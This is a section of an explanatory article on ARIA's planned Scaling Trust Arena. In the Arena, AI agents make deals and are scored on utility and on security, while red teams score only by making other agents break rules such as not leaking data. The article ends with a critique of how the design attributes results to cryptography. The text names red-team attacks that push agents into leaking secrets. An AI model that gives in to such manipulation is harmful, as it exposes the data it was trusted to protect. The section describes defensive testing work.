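### ARIA's Scaling Trust Arena

None of these experiments compares how often agents reach a deal with and without cryptographic evidence. The Diplomacy test comes closest, but it was about alliances in a game and relied on a promise of protection in the agents' instructions. A useful test would also need to measure which secrets agents reveal while making deals.

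ARIA plans to measure both utility and security in its Scaling Trust Arena. ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026), which sought a partner to build the arena, proposes a separate score for each. *Utility* is how well an agent completes its task, and *security* is how well it obeys rules such as not leaking certain data. An agent that never communicated with others would have perfect security but no utility. Secondary scores would cover cost and performance across different challenges.

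Red teams would score only by making other agents break their security rules. ARIA also plans to enter its own agent and red team as baselines. The proposal tentatively sets aside £250,000 in prizes each quarter and £1 million for each season. ARIA's *Programme Thesis Scaling Trust* (2026) adds that organisers may repeat challenges to get statistically meaningful results, and that contestants should publish their work afterwards, as far as is safe.

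ARIA now plans a more physical Arena, a site in the UK where agents will run organisations in a small economy, make payments, operate machines and sell real products. ARIA originally planned to launch it in the third quarter of 2026, and the request for proposals put the full launch in October. It has published an initial specification and now expects to open the Arena in early 2027.

Rewarding attackers should reveal weaknesses that cooperative tests miss, though a failed attack doesn't prove that an agent is secure. The results may also be hard to attribute to cryptography, because the March proposal lets contestants use any agent design and doesn't require them to use the same communication protocol. A team might win because it has better proofs, a better model or a more cautious prompt. To isolate the effect of cryptographic evidence, the organisers would have to run the same agents on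 the same tasks with and without it, and count both deals and leaks.
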